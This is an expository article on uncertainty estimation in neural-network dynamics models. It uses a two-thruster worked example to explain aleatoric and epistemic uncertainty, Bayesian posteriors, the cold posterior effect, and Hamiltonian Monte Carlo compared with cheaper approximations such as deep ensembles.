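# How deep networks estimate uncertainty about the dynamics they learn, and why the methods disagree

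## Learned dynamics and the two kinds of uncertainty

A dynamics model is a neural network that takes a system's current state and an action and predicts the next state. For a drone, the state might consist of position, tilt and velocity, and the action might be four motor speeds. The model would then predict the drone's state a fiftieth of a second later. Engineers use such models for planning. A program tries many action sequences on the model and picks the one with the best predicted result before moving the real machine. To look more than one step ahead, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model along with the next action, which produces a multi-step prediction, or rollout.

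A plan made this way depends on accurate predictions, but a learned model predicts well in some situations and badly in others. Researchers have therefore built networks that output each prediction with an estimate of how far off it may be for lack of data. Some methods train several networks and compare their outputs. Others put a probability distribution over the network's weights (the adjustable numbers set by training) and approximate it by optimisation or random sampling. These methods often give quite different uncertainty estimates from the same data, partly because their algorithms differ and partly because nobody can directly measure the quantity they all estimate.

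### Fitting a model to recorded transitions

The training data are a log of what the real system did. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, write the log as N records, each with a state s, the action a taken in that state, and the state s′ that followed. In the simplest design the network outputs one predicted next state, and training reduces the distance between prediction and record. In the probabilistic design the network outputs the mean μ and the variance σ² of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next state. Training then raises the probability that this distribution gives to the recorded outcomes. When the state is a single number, each record adds the following to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

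(μ(s, a) − s′)² / σ²(s, a) + log σ²(s, a)

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a prediction error in the left-hand term but increases the logarithmic term. For a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. The network can therefore learn how much outcomes actually vary where the logged data contain many similar records.

The loss is summed only over recorded transitions, so a trained network can return confident predictions for states and actions absent from its log. The network outputs a mean and a variance for any input, but far from the recorded data the loss constrains neither, and both depend on whatever weights happened to fit the data elsewhere. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values there. It may be very large or very small, and a very small value looks the same as one supported by data.

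Other learned models have this problem too. In their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out that ordinary training yields probabilities but no information about how far to trust them. Their example is an image classifier that mislabeled two photographs while giving its answers probabilities of 83% and 88%. The damage can be worse with a dynamics model, because a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find actions whose outcomes are worse than the model predicts.

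### A vehicle with two thrusters

A very small case makes all this computable. A vehicle has two thrusters, and a command (a1, a2) sets each of them anywhere from full reverse, −1, to full forward, 1. Over one time step the vehicle's velocity changes by

w1·a1 + w2·a2 + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The engineer knows this formula and the noise variance but does not know the weights w1 and w2. She has run three trials, all with both thrusters at 1, and measured changes of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6. How uncertain should a model fitted to these trials be about the tested command (1, 1), and how uncertain about the untested command (1, −1), with the thrusters in opposition?

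For the tested command, the model predicts w1 + w2. The sum of squared misses over the three trials is 3(w1 + w2 − 1.6)² + 2, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1.6 gives the minimum of 2. Here are four such pairs.

| w1 | w2 | Sum of squared misses | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
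| 10 | −8.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 18.4 |

The trials give no reason to prefer one row to another, but a training run will still end on one of them. Suppose it uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and both weights start at 0. Since a1 and a2 were equal in every trial, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and they stop at 0.8 each. The trained model then predicts a change of 0 for the untested command, with a noise variance of 1, so it gives the outcome a 68% probability of falling between −1 and 1. That narrow interval comes from the weights' starting values, and no trial supports it.

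The example is linear and has two weights, whereas a deep network is nonlinear and may have millions. The example can show why a method goes right or wrong, but a method's error on two thrusters does not indicate how large its error will be on a deep network.

### Noise and ignorance

The engineer cannot predict the next measurement exactly, for two reasons. First, there is noise, so her prediction would typically miss by about 1 even if she knew both weights perfectly. Statisticians call this unpredictability in the system itself aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not remove it. Second, she does not know the weights exactly. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right, and more data would reduce it.

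Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare someone about to flip a coin with someone who knows no Swahili and is asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Both people may put the odds at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic, while no available information would resolve the uncertainty about the coin, which is aleatoric. For dynamics, Chua and colleagues attribute aleatoric uncertainty to noise in the process and in the measurements, and epistemic uncertainty to having too little data to determine the dynamics uniquely. They write that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data.

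That limit needs a qualification, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data that bear on the question asked, and even a large log can contain none. In the thruster example, a thousand further trials with both thrusters at 1 would determine w1 + w2 very closely but leave w1 − w2 exactly as unknown as before. A single trial at (1, −1) would reduce uncertainty about the untested command more than all thousand.

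If the engineer had to commit to one prediction, she might not care which kind of uncertainty she faced. The difference matters to her when she can decline to act or run another experiment. Chua and colleagues note that an exploration program that cannot tell the two apart may keep choosing actions with noisy outcomes to gather information, even though there is nothing to learn from the noise.

The division between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. Suppose that wind causes much of the vehicle's noise. If the engineer gives the model readings from a wind sensor, part of the scatter becomes predictable and the aleatoric uncertainty falls. But the model now has another weight to learn, so its epistemic uncertainty rises until she collects more trials. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same argument for any added input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification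 for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split a modelling convention that is not intrinsic to the data. Any figure for epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the choice of inputs and model.

### Prior, posterior and averaged prediction

Bayesian statistics turns ignorance of the weights into a probability distribution. It begins with a prior, p(w), the distribution over weights that one assumes before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data D to give the posterior:

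p(w | D) = p(w) · p(D | w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the probability of the recorded outcomes if the weights were w, and p(D) is a constant that makes the total come to 1. A posterior concentrated in a small region means little epistemic uncertainty about the weights, and a broad one means a lot. To predict the outcome y for an input x, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

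p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For the two thrusters, p(D | w) depends on the weights only through their sum. The four pairs in the table all make the three measurements equally probable, so the ratios of their posterior probabilities equal the ratios of their prior probabilities. Along that line, the posterior for w1 − w2 comes entirely from the prior. Dropping the prior, or implicitly replacing it with a different one, will change a method's estimate for the untested command but barely change its estimate for the tested one.

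In a deep network, the link between weights and predictions is less direct. Weight space is the set of all possible weight settings, and function space is the set of input-output functions those settings produce. Many settings can produce the same function. For instance, the units in a single hidden layer of ten can be arranged in any of 3,628,800 orders, with their weights attached, without changing the network's function. A posterior can therefore be very spread out in weight space but give nearly identical predictions. Conversely, a small change to an influential weight can alter the predictions substantially. Planning requires the spread in function space at the particular state and action being considered, but many of the methods approximate the posterior in weight space.

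### Splitting the total into two parts

The posterior predictive mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin. The probability of heads is ½ if one knows that the coin is fair, and the averaged probability is also ½ if one knows nothing about its bias and regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the individual models before averaging.

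For a continuous outcome such as a velocity, the usual separation rests on a textbook identity, the law of total variance. Take M equally weighted models, which may be samples from a posterior or separately trained networks. Model m predicts a mean μₘ with a noise variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means. Then

total variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. Suppose two models predict means of 1 and 3, each with a noise variance of 1. The average noise variance is 1. Each mean is 1 away from their average of 2, so the variance of the means is also 1, and the total variance is 2. If both models instead predicted a mean of 2 with a noise variance of 2, the total would be the same, but all of it would be aleatoric.

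The formula's output depends heavily on which models are used. For the untested command, the pairs (0.8, 0.8) and (3, −1.4) from the thruster table predict 0 and 4.4, which gives an epistemic variance of 4.84. For the tested command, both predict 1.6, so the epistemic variance is 0. That zero must be wrong, because an average of three measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, has a variance of 1/3, so the trials leave some doubt about w1 + w2. The error comes from the choice of models, since two models that both fit the data as closely as possible are a poor sample of the models that the data allow.

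For an outcome that falls into categories, such as whether the vehicle will touch the dock or miss it, the standard measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. Gillis and Trappenberg give the split as

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy counts as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic. The mutual information is the amount one should expect to learn about which model is right by seeing the outcome. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the vehicle touches the dock and another gives 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If both models had given 0.5, the mutual information would have been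 0, because seeing the outcome could not favour either model.

By the same formula, the mutual information for the coin known to be fair is 0. For the coin of unknown bias, the average entropy over all biases is 0.721 bits, which leaves 0.279 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Critics have found cases in which mutual information stays low even though the models clearly differ. It is still the common choice for categorical outcomes, as the variance formula is for continuous ones.

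### What to check an estimate against

Researchers can test a model's total uncertainty by comparing its predictions with observed outcomes. A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur. Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. If a model's Gaussian predictions are calibrated, the interval within one standard deviation of the mean has a coverage of about 68%.

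Good average coverage can hide poor coverage on some inputs, though. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which has to hold at each input separately. If 95 of 100 commands resemble the training data, and the intervals cover 70% of outcomes for those commands and 30% for the other 5, marginal coverage is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68%. The model passes the overall test but fails on the commands for which an engineer would most want a warning.

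No such test exists for the epistemic part alone, because it has no observable true value. Suppose the engineer fires the thrusters in opposition and measures a change of 2. The model that predicted 0 was off by 2, but the measurement can't be used to determine what epistemic variance the model should have reported beforehand. The vehicle's real weights are two fixed numbers. The variance describes the engineer's information about them, which consists of three trials, a prior and an assumed formula. A second engineer with a different prior could correctly report a different variance from the same trials. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that data normally contain no "ground truth" uncertainty, so researchers judge estimates by their usefulness. One check is to let a classifier abstain on the cases where its stated uncertainty is highest. If the estimates are good, accuracy on the remaining cases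 should rise.

Calling an estimate of epistemic uncertainty too high or too low therefore requires a reference. One option is the exact posterior, which is correct by definition for a given prior, model and noise assumption, so any difference from it is error introduced by the approximate method. With a Gaussian prior on the two thruster weights, Bayes' rule gives this posterior in closed form. Deep networks have no closed-form posterior. For them, Gillis and Trappenberg treat long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm, as the gold standard when each step uses the full dataset. They add that approximations that need less computation often differ from it substantially.

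The alternative is held-out error, the model's prediction error on real transitions kept out of training. It tests predictions against the actual system, so it also captures misspecification, where no setting of the weights matches reality or the noise assumption is wrong. But a single error combines noise with ignorance, and the test needs trials in the region where data are missing. An algorithm can also reproduce the exact posterior and still do badly on held-out error if the prior was poor or the vehicle does not obey the formula.

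## The exact posterior over a network's weights

For a dynamics model with weights w, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one factor for each record in the log:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · ∏ p(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ, w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and stands in for division by the constant p(D). With Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ², taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(w | D) = log p(w) − Σ (sᵢ′ − f(sᵢ, aᵢ; w))² / 2σ² + constant

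Here f is the next state that the network predicts. The weight setting with the highest posterior density is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, setting. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on 0, log p(w) penalises large weights, so searching for the MAP setting is ordinary training with that penalty added. Bayesian prediction instead uses the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighted by their posterior density.

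### The posterior for the two thrusters

Suppose the engineer gives w1 and w2 independent standard normal priors, meaning Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The log posterior is then quadratic in the weights, so the posterior is Gaussian too. The easiest way to find it is through the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, because precisions add. The prior contributes the identity matrix, and each trial at (1, 1) with noise variance 1 contributes a matrix of ones:

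precision = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + 3 · [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[4, 3], [3, 4]]

covariance = (1/7) · [[4, −3], [−3, 4]]

Each weight has a posterior mean of 4.8/7, or 0.686, where 4.8 is the sum of the three measurements. The covariance between the weights is negative because the trials constrain their sum: if w1 is larger than expected, w2 is probably smaller. The epistemic variance for a command (a1, a2) is a1² Var(w1) + a2² Var(w2) + 2·a1·a2·Cov(w1, w2), which gives

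tested command (1, 1): 4/7 + 4/7 − 6/7 = 2/7, or about 0.286

untested command (1, −1): 4/7 + 4/7 + 6/7 = 2

Adding the noise gives total variances of 1.286 and 3. For the untested command, the one-standard-deviation interval is −1.73 to 1.73, compared with −1 to 1 from the single trained model.

The three measurements contribute a precision of 3 for w1 + w2, and its prior variance of 2 contributes another 1/2, so its posterior variance is 1/3.5, or 2/7. The variance for the untested command, w1 − w2, comes entirely from the prior and is still 2 after the third trial. Both variances depend on the choice of prior.

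| Prior variance of each weight | Epistemic variance, tested command | Epistemic variance, untested command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.328 | 20 |

The prior also assumes that the two weights are independent. If the thrusters came off the same production line, the engineer might give their weights a correlation of 0.9. The prior variance of w1 − w2 would then be 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the posterior variance would again be the same as the prior variance.

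### Why a deep network has no such formula

In a deep network, each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to the result (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*). The squared error is then no longer quadratic in the weights, and the posterior is not a Gaussian or any other distribution with a known formula. Both p(D) and the posterior predictive become integrals over all the weights at once. A grid with ten values of each weight takes 100 evaluations for the two thrusters. A modest dynamics model with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 units and 6 outputs has 43,200 weights, not counting the constant terms, so the same grid would need 10 to the power 43,200 evaluations.

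The posterior also has an awkward shape. Take a network with one input and two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU):

f(x) = v1 · max(0, u1·x) + v2 · max(0, u2·x)

With u1 = v1 = 1 and u2 = v2 = −1, the output equals x for every input. Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the function. Halfway between these two settings, all four weights are 0, so the output is always 0. If the data follow y = x, both settings fit equally well but the midpoint fits badly, so the loss is non-convex. Multiplying u1 by any positive number and dividing v1 by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. Good settings therefore form curves, and the posterior varies along each curve only because the prior does.

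Averaging the weights doesn't work here. The posterior gives the two arrangements equal probability, so both units have the same mean weights, and a network with two identical units outputs 0 for all positive inputs or all negative ones. For the thrusters, though, the mean weights give exactly the mean prediction. With a deep network, researchers have to average the predictions instead, and in practice they replace the integral with an average over a finite number of sampled weight settings. Among deep networks, only idealised ones with infinitely wide layers have exact formulas.

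### Priors chosen for convenience

In a classical statistical model with few weights, the prior soon matters little as data accumulate. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) points out that deep networks typically have at least as many weights as training records, so the prior still affects the posterior. Even so, the usual prior is an independent Gaussian on each weight. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that priors on weights are easy to sample and to handle mathematically, but that with so many weights it is hard to tell what they imply about the data. Nobody can interpret a variance of 1 for one weight among 43,200 the way the engineer can for a thruster.

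Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew weights from a standard normal prior for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and ran the resulting networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes, regardless of the photograph. Averaged over many draws, the predictions were close to uniform, which seems reasonable before training, but the individual functions were implausible as image classifiers.

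Changing the width of the prior does not give simple control over the result. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) varied the width for the same network and data. Wider priors made the network much more confident before training, but the confidence of the exact posterior stayed low throughout. The thruster table, where the prior variance directly affects the answer, is therefore a poor guide to setting a deep network's prior.

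### Undetermined weights and shifted inputs

Weights that the data leave undetermined can also spoil the averaged prediction. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers on test images that differ from the training images (covariate shift). They approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the compute-intensive reference sampler. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, averaging over the posterior of a ResNet-20 beat a single MAP network by more than 5%. On heavily pixelated images, averaging got 44% right, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

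Their simplest explanation uses handwritten digits. The pixels near the border are black (value 0) in every training image. The first-layer weights attached to them always multiply 0, so they don't affect the fit, and their posterior is the same as their prior. A posterior sample therefore contains random values for these weights. If a test image has noise at the border, these weights pass it into the network. In MAP training, the penalty pushes the same weights to 0, so noise at the border has no effect.

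Izmailov et al. prove the same result for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant over the training set, given independent Gaussian priors on the first layer. This applies to the thruster log, where a1 − a2 is 0 in every trial. The thruster model's mean prediction is still unharmed, because positive and negative values of w1 − w2 cancel and the average is 0, the same as the MAP prediction. Izmailov et al. note that models linear in their weights usually avoid the problem in this way. A ReLU unit prevents the cancellation because it replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If an undetermined weight has a standard normal posterior and its input shifts from 0 to 5, the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 2.

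The MAP network's behaviour is better when the unseen direction doesn't matter. Noise at the border of an image carries no information about the digit, so ignoring it is right. But the difference between two thruster settings may strongly affect the vehicle, and the MAP prediction of 0 for the untested command is a guess. These experiments measured classification accuracy, so they don't show that a wide posterior is a bad warning signal for a planner.

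As a remedy, Izmailov and his co-authors designed a prior, EmpCov, whose variance in each direction of the first layer follows the variance of the training inputs in that direction. This protects a classifier from irrelevant noise, and it improved accuracy on most shifted images, though the MAP network still did better on some. But if the engineer logs many trials at different power levels, always with the two thrusters equal, an EmpCov prior would give w1 − w2 almost no variance. Her model would then show almost no epistemic uncertainty about firing the thrusters in opposition, even though she has no data on that case and needs the warning.

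### Cold posteriors

The exact posterior can also predict poorly on test data that resemble the training data. Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found that the averaged predictions were worse than those of one conventionally trained network. They then raised the posterior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) · p(w)]^(1/T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 this is the exact posterior, and lower values concentrate it around its peaks. Accuracy improved greatly once T fell below 1/10, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions beat those of both the exact posterior and the single network. A second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. The improvement in predictions when T is below 1 is called the cold posterior effect.

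Cooling to T = 0.1 amounts to counting every record ten times and, if the prior is Gaussian, dividing its variance by ten. Many researchers cool only the likelihood, p(D | w). For the thrusters, the choice of whether to cool the prior too matters most where there are no data.

| Distribution over the weights | Epistemic variance, tested command | Epistemic variance, untested command |
|---|---|---|
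| Exact posterior | 0.286 | 2 |
| Whole posterior cooled to T = 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood alone cooled to T = 0.1 | 0.033 | 2 |

Cooling the whole posterior cuts the stated uncertainty about the untested command tenfold, even though nobody has tried that command. Noci and colleagues remark that the two versions are interchangeable if one also searches over prior variances. For example, a prior variance of 10 with the whole posterior cooled to 0.1 matches the last row of the table.

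If the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood, T = 1 is the best temperature on average. A gain from cooling therefore points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling. Wenzel et al. tested their sampler on small networks with data generated from the prior. It agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at T = 1. Later work found that cooling also helps in models whose posterior can be computed exactly, including the linear regressions in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024). Poor sampling may contribute to the gain in some cases, but it isn't necessary for it.

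### Explanations for the effect

One possible cause is data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues reran the image experiment without augmentation, and the effect disappeared. Noci and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. According to Marek and colleagues, Kapoor and others found that the usual way of adding augmented copies undercounts the data, which weakens the likelihood, and that cooling restores its weight. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the film-review network showed the effect without it, and the effect also persisted in a model that Nabarro and others built to handle augmentation correctly. A dynamics model trained on its raw log would not have the undercounting problem,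 since it uses no augmented copies.

Laurence Aitchison proposed that the cold posterior effect comes from how people assemble benchmark datasets. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if S people independently agree on its label. If the model gives a label probability 0.8 and S = 3, the probability that all three people choose it is 0.8³ = 0.512. The correct likelihood is therefore the ordinary one raised to the power S, which is a cold likelihood with T = 1/S. Noci and his co-authors simulated the labellers with trained networks and found a cold posterior effect, but only when they filtered the test set in the same way as the training set. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are also curated but show no effect without augmentation, which counts against curation as a general explanation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation accounts for only part of the effect.

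The evidence against the prior is more worrying for dynamics models, whose logs are often short. Noci's group trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096, without augmentation. The cold posterior effect had been absent on the full set, but it appeared on the subsets and was stronger on smaller ones. The prior can explain this because it has more influence when there are fewer records, whereas curation can't, since a random subset is as curated as the full set. Wenzel's group had already found that no choice of variance for the Gaussian prior removed the effect. Marek's group had more success with a prior that directly favours confident predictions on the training inputs, which at T = 1 nearly matched a cold posterior.

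A single temperature can't correct a bad prior for every command, though. Suppose the weights that describe real vehicles vary with a variance of 0.1, so the engineer's prior variance was ten times too large. The right epistemic variance for the untested command is then 0.2, which is exactly what she gets by cooling her whole posterior to T = 0.1. For the tested command, cooling reduces the stated variance from 0.286 to 0.029. It doesn't change the mean prediction, whose squared error, averaged over such vehicles and excluding noise, is 0.249. The exact posterior's variance was therefore about right for this command, and the cooled posterior's is nearly nine times too small.

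Zhang and his co-authors connect these causes through underfitting. In their usage, a posterior underfits if some other distribution over the weights has both a lower training loss and a lower test loss. Let λ = 1/T, cool only the likelihood, and let G be the training loss −log p(D | w) averaged over the cooled posterior. Then

dG/dλ = −Var(log p(D | w))

A variance is never negative, so cooling can't raise this training loss, and it reduces the loss whenever the sampled settings differ in how well they fit. If cooling also lowers the test loss, the original posterior was underfitting. The argument is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition and doesn't identify which assumption caused the poor fit. It also doesn't cover cooling of the whole posterior. Zhang gives the difference between these two kinds of cooling as a reason why larger networks showed a stronger effect in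 Wenzel's experiments and a weaker one in his own.

Underfitting at least explains which way the temperature should move. If the engineer had assumed a noise variance of 4 when the true value was 1, her posterior would have given the measurements too little weight. Cooling the likelihood to T = 1/4 would give exactly the posterior for the correct variance. If she had assumed too little noise, she would have needed a temperature above 1. Zhang found both cases in linear regression, and he argues that a cooled posterior is always an exact posterior for some other likelihood and prior. In a classifier, that prior depends on the training inputs and favours weights that give confident predictions.

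Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one cause. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in reinforcement learning, for networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action. In 50 runs at each of five temperatures on a set of small video games, lower temperatures went with higher scores, even though such agents use uncertainty to explore and cooling deliberately understates it. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) examines an exactly solvable generative model and then a deep one. In the deep model, the best temperature moved from above 1 to below 1 as the prior became stronger, which fits the view that a bad prior causes the effect. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes the opposite adjustment, giving the likelihood less weight, as typically helpful when a simulator is misspecified. This evidence still best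 fits Noci's 2021 conclusion that augmentation, curation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone, so we should not expect a simple fix.

### What the exact posterior is a standard for

Wenzel and his co-authors asked what use a more accurate approximation is if the true posterior predicts poorly. Approximation error can still be measured against that posterior. If a method meant to approximate the engineer's posterior returns 0.5 for the untested command instead of 2, its approximation error is 1.5, regardless of how the vehicle later behaves.

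The same comparison can't show that a variance of 2 suits the real vehicle. An exact posterior is calibrated on average over vehicles whose network weights follow the prior, but the engineer has one vehicle and a prior she picked for convenience. An inaccurate method may well predict better than the exact posterior because its error happens to offset a bad prior. Better predictions are a good reason to use the method on similar problems, but they don't make it a better approximation of the posterior, and its error may not offset the prior on a new log or a different command.

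## Drawing samples from the posterior with Markov chains

To average a deep network's predictions over its posterior, researchers need samples, which are weight settings drawn in proportion to their posterior probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithms generate these samples as a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each setting depends only on the one before. They choose each new setting using only differences and slopes of log p(w | D), so they don't need to compute the constant p(D).

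### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height is U(w) = −log p(w | D). The valleys are the weight settings with high posterior density. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum m, with one standard normal number for each weight.
2. Simulate the motion for a fixed time τ, the trajectory length, in small steps of size Δ. Each step updates the momentum, the weights and the momentum again: m ← m − (Δ/2)·∇U(w), then w ← w + Δ·m, then m ← m − (Δ/2)·∇U(w). Here ∇U is the slope of U with respect to every weight.
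3. Compute the total energy H = U(w) + ½|m|² before and after the motion, and accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H before − H after)). After a rejection, the old weights count once more as a sample.

Frictionless motion conserves energy, so a perfect simulation would never lead to a rejection. Simulating the motion with a finite Δ introduces errors, and the third step corrects for them. Suppose the thruster model's weights are (0.8, 0.8), the random momentum is (1, −0.5) and Δ is 0.1. One update moves the weights to (0.896, 0.746) and raises H by 0.0007, which gives an acceptance probability of 99.9%.

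If the trajectory is too short, successive samples are nearly the same. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues recommend a trajectory length of τ = πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, this is the shortest trajectory whose end point depends only on the random momentum and not on the starting position. For the thrusters, α is 1 and τ is 1.57, or about 16 updates. The posterior for w1 − w2 is the same as its prior, so each iteration yields an almost independent value for it. The posterior for w1 + w2 is narrower than the rule assumes, so its successive values have a correlation of about −0.53.

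HMC is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run. The first samples depend on where the chain started, so users discard an initial stretch, the burn-in. The estimate is still noisy because the remaining samples are finite in number. With 100 independent samples, the engineer's estimate of the epistemic variance for the untested command would have a standard error of about 0.28 around the true value of 2.

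Most of the computation goes into ∇U, which is a sum over every record in the log, so each update takes a full pass over the data. Each sample takes τ/Δ updates. The step size Δ has to be small because of the narrowest directions of the posterior, while the trajectory length τ has to be large because of the broad ones.

### A reference posterior for deep networks

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights, using 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. They modified the network so that its posterior was smooth and its outputs for one image did not depend on the other images. They also ran HMC on a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on one for IMDB film reviews.

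For CIFAR-10, the prior variance was 1/5, so τ was 0.70. With a step size of 0.00001, one sample took 70,248 passes over the data, or roughly an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Larger steps would have needed fewer passes, but in a trial, making the steps 50 times larger lowered the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%. The group ran three chains, discarding 50 samples and keeping 240 from each. The whole run took over 60 million passes, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks (networks of one design trained separately from different random starting weights).

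They checked convergence with R-hat, which compares the variance of the samples pooled from all chains with the average variance within a chain. A value near 1 means the chains cover the same range. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. For the weights, most values were low but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. Differences in the order of the hidden units could cause this without affecting the predictions.

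Chains can mix well in function space without having found the whole posterior. Izmailov's group acknowledge that most of the probability may lie in regions that no chain has reached. Suppose a posterior has two peaks, or modes, of equal probability. One predicts −3 for an unfamiliar command and the other 3, each with a variance of 1. The correct epistemic variance is 1 + 9 = 10. If all three chains start near the first mode and stay there, R-hat will be close to 1 and all three will give a variance of 1. A check on test inputs also covers only those inputs, so the chains may still disagree about other commands.

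### Measuring agreement with the reference

Izmailov and colleagues then compared methods that need less computation with the HMC samples, using two measures. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. If one method gives the vehicle a 90% chance of touching the dock and the other gives it 60%, they agree because both rank contact first, but their total variation on that input is 0.3.

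The table gives both measures for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and for images corrupted by, for example, noise or blur. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and stochastic gradient HMC are samplers that use a small random subset of the data at each step. Mean-field inference fits a distribution that treats the weights as independent.

| Method | Agreement, ordinary | Total variation, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
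|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Deep ensembles came about as close to the reference as SGLD did, even though ensemble training doesn't sample from a posterior. Mean-field inference, which explicitly approximates the posterior, was further away. The first row also shows that one HMC chain matched the other two less well on corrupted images, so the reference is least precise on unfamiliar inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most.

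On ordinary images, HMC was the most accurate at 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for SGLD, 88.5% for the deep ensemble and 83.4% for a single network. The ensemble, the mean-field network and the single network all gave more confident predictions than HMC, while SGLD's were slightly less confident. HMC's confidence was also somewhat better for detecting unfamiliar images. The usual score for this is the probability that a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than to a familiar one. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853, but a specialised detector reached 0.991.

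Agreement and total variation both compare averaged predictions, so they don't test the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The two dock models that predict 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, as does a pair that both predict 0.5, so the total variation between the pairs is 0 even though only the first pair disagrees. A method can therefore match the reference well on both measures and still misstate how much of its uncertainty more data would remove.

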